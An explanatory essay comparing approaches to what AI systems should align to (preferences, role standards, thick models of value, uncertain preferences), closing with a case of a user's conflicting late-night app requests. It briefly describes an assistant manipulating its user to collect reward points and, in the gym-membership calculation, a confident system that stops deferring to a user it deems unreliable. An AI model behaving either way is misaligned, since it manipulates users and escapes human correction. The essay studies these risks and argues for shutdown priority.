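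Giving an AI system incomplete preferences might also make it safer. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for solving a crossword and 4 for filling in a tax form, and tries to collect as many points as it can over the year. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for crosswords. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it no preference between a year of crosswords and a year of tax forms, while it still tries to do each task well. It would then gain nothing by influencing what the user asks for. They accept that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

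### Goals as a loose description

A more radical view is that people have no underlying goals to find, even incomplete ones. Most people spend each day doing much what they did the day before. On this view, "she wants to be healthy" roughly summarizes some of a woman's habits and stops being useful when pressed for too much detail. Eating pizza late at night is then another of her habits, and it doesn't interfere with any underlying goal.

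A speculative theory of the brain supports this view. It holds that people learn many separate behaviours from basic rewards such as food and warmth, and that nothing makes these behaviours fit together. A well-fed person gets fewer strong rewards of this kind and relies more on ideas about how one ought to live, absorbed from language and the people around her. These ideas can gain appeal simply because she keeps hearing them alongside things she already likes. Any part of the system can change as she learns, so no part of her brain stores a fixed utility function. This would explain why people often act against the values they profess, change them after a conversation, or don't know what they want from life.

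The theory goes well beyond the evidence from neuroscience. Even if it is right, someone can have stable preferences without a stored utility function. A good chess player has no formula for the value of a position, but she reliably prefers some positions to others. Habits also can't explain everything people do. If the usual road to her mother's house is closed, a woman will take one she has never used. It is hard to explain that without saying she wants to see her mother. Explaining what people do by their goals seems to work well when the goal is as definite as this, and less well when it is as broad as a good life.

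If sceptics about goals are right, a system can still help with definite aims, relieve pain and do what people ask. It could also learn what people mean by words such as "kind" and "fair" from the way they use them, much as children do, even though no exact definition exists. But it would be unwise to turn those loose ideas into a precise score and maximise it. People formed the ideas in ordinary situations, and a system maximising the score would soon reach situations where the ideas give no clear guidance.

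### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't go as far as this, but they think preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and those can change even when people learn nothing new. They may also stop wanting things because their circumstances put them out of reach. If a woman who could never afford to study says she doesn't want to, learning more about university may not change her answer.

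"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. A tax program need only meet the standards for doing taxes well. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include admitting uncertainty about what someone wants and not pretending that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It would give a woman thinking of emigrating the information she needs and leave the decision to her. It would also let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm other people.

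Developers may already be doing some of this. In RLHF, they often ask raters which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, and raters can judge that without wanting the answer themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore see the ratings as evidence about what makes a good answer, and think calling them the raters' preferences is misleading.

A standard for assistants doesn't remove the need to learn what each user wants. An assistant can know that it ought to respect a user's values and still be wrong about what they are, so confabulation and false memories remain a problem. But the assistant can use the standard to decide what to do when it is unsure, which it can't do with a list of the user's preferences.

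An employer might think a good assistant would report an employee who is looking for another job, while the employee thinks it would keep her search secret. If they negotiate a compromise, it could reflect the employer's greater power more than any sound idea of what an assistant should be.

### Recording reasons as well as rankings

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems should directly represent the values behind preferences. A preference ranking can show that a man puts his career before his relationships, but not whether he does so from ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to correct this by "laundering" preferences, for example by leaving out choices people make while addicted. The paper objects that a list of preferences can't show what counts as addiction or full information, so economists have to bring in standards from elsewhere.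 This objection is close to Sugden's point about attention.

They also criticise writing values down in ordinary language and leaving a language model to interpret them. For instance, a rule against offensive language might lead an AI moderator to ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

Their alternative is "thick models of value". A thick concept, such as honesty or beauty, both describes and evaluates, whereas "better" only evaluates. A thick model would record how a person's values support one another, for example that she cares about her health so that she can be there for her children. This could help in new situations. If a user asks for help with her health, and the assistant learns that by health she means energy and enjoyment more than a long life, it might suggest dancing before it suggests a strict diet.

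Edelman and colleagues argue that even people who study preferences need some theory of value, because they can't ask about every possible pair of options. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask them whether they would tell a friend a painful truth. The researcher has to know something about integrity to see that this is a good question.

This is a strong reason to think about values before designing a survey. However, thick models depend on the reasons people give, which are often less reliable than their choices, as with the shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings. A system could check a reason by testing whether it predicts new choices, but a person who has adopted a false reason may start to act on it.

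The models also have to distinguish values from other influences. Edelman and colleagues say they want to leave people free to hold different values, while separating values from passing fads and addictions. But a teenager who collects trainers may say that this is how he keeps his friends. Somebody has to decide whether to record the collecting as a fad or as a sign that he values friendship, and the teenager may disagree with the decision. Few working examples exist so far, so it isn't clear how often such disputes would arise.

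### The case for keeping preferences

One can accept most of these criticisms and still think preferences are the best target, provided that the system treats its estimates of them as uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues set out the three principles on which the computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his approach. The system's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

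Uncertainty gives the system a reason to ask. Suppose it could cancel a woman's gym membership. It estimates a 60% chance that cancelling would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Cancelling without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the system asks first and she always answers correctly, it will cancel only when that helps her, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

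People don't always answer correctly. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking her is worth 6 − 10*e*, which still beats acting alone if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. But if the system is 90% sure that cancelling would benefit her, cancelling at once is worth 8 and asking is worth 9 − 10*e*, so asking is better only if she is wrong less than 10% of the time. A confident system that rates its user as unreliable will stop asking her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that learns from a rational person's preferences will always stay under her supervision. If she makes errors, the system must at least keep track of its own uncertainty.

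Evidence of human irrationality can be dangerous because the more errors a system expects from its user, the less reason it has to let her overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues would give a person's shutdown command absolute priority, so that no benefit from finishing a task could outweigh it. The system would obey even if she stopped it by mistake, but that usually does less harm than being unable to stop it.

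The gym calculation also assumes there is a correct answer for her to give. If she has no settled preference, *e* has no meaning, and her reply may create a preference instead of reporting one. Asking can still be worthwhile, because it lets her make the decision.

The best argument for preferences may be political. Role standards and thick models both need someone to judge what a good assistant does or what counts as a value, and that person may have little in common with the user. A system that starts from the user's preferences at least has to find out what she thinks. Its designer also makes judgements, for instance about which of the user's choices are errors, but the user can challenge those judgements more easily if the system has to justify them by what she wants.

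### When a person's wants conflict

The views lead to different conclusions when someone wants different things at different times. In January, a woman tells her assistant to block all social apps on her phone after 10 p.m. One Sunday in March, after looking at how little she has been sleeping, she says she would like to message her sister at night but not scroll her feed. She forgets to change the setting. At 11 p.m. the following Wednesday, she asks the assistant to unblock everything.

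| View | What the assistant would do | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | Keep the feed blocked if tiredness explains her request | Whether wanting the feed at night is an error |
| Respect for choices | Unblock everything | Whether January's choice can bind her now |
| Idealisation | Allow messages but not the feed | Whether Sunday's reflection was good enough |
| Incomplete preferences | Set out the options without ranking them | Whether she really can't rank them |
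| Scepticism about goals | Deal with her request without looking for a deeper aim | Which of her habits are worth supporting |
| Role standards | Remind her of the rule, then do as she asks | Whether a good assistant would refuse |
| Thick models of value | Allow messages, because she values her sister | Whether the feed also matters to her |
| Uncertain preferences | Ask, and prefer a step she can reverse | How far to trust a tired answer |

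The messages are the easy part, because she wants them tonight and wanted them on Sunday. Only the rule she made in January forbids them, and she probably made it without thinking of her sister, so the assistant should allow the messages at once.

The feed is a harder case. She made the rule for nights like this one, so her request alone is a weak reason to drop it, but an assistant that flatly refused would be acting as a guardian she never asked for. Her earlier wish also matters less here than a patient's does before a painful operation, because an hour of scrolling does much less harm and she can go back to the rule tomorrow. The assistant could remind her what she said on Sunday and wait ten minutes. If she still wants the feed, the assistant should open it and ask her at the weekend whether she wants to keep the rule. If she had asked it to unblock a gambling site where she once lost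 her savings, a delay until morning would be easier to justify, especially if she had agreed to it in January.
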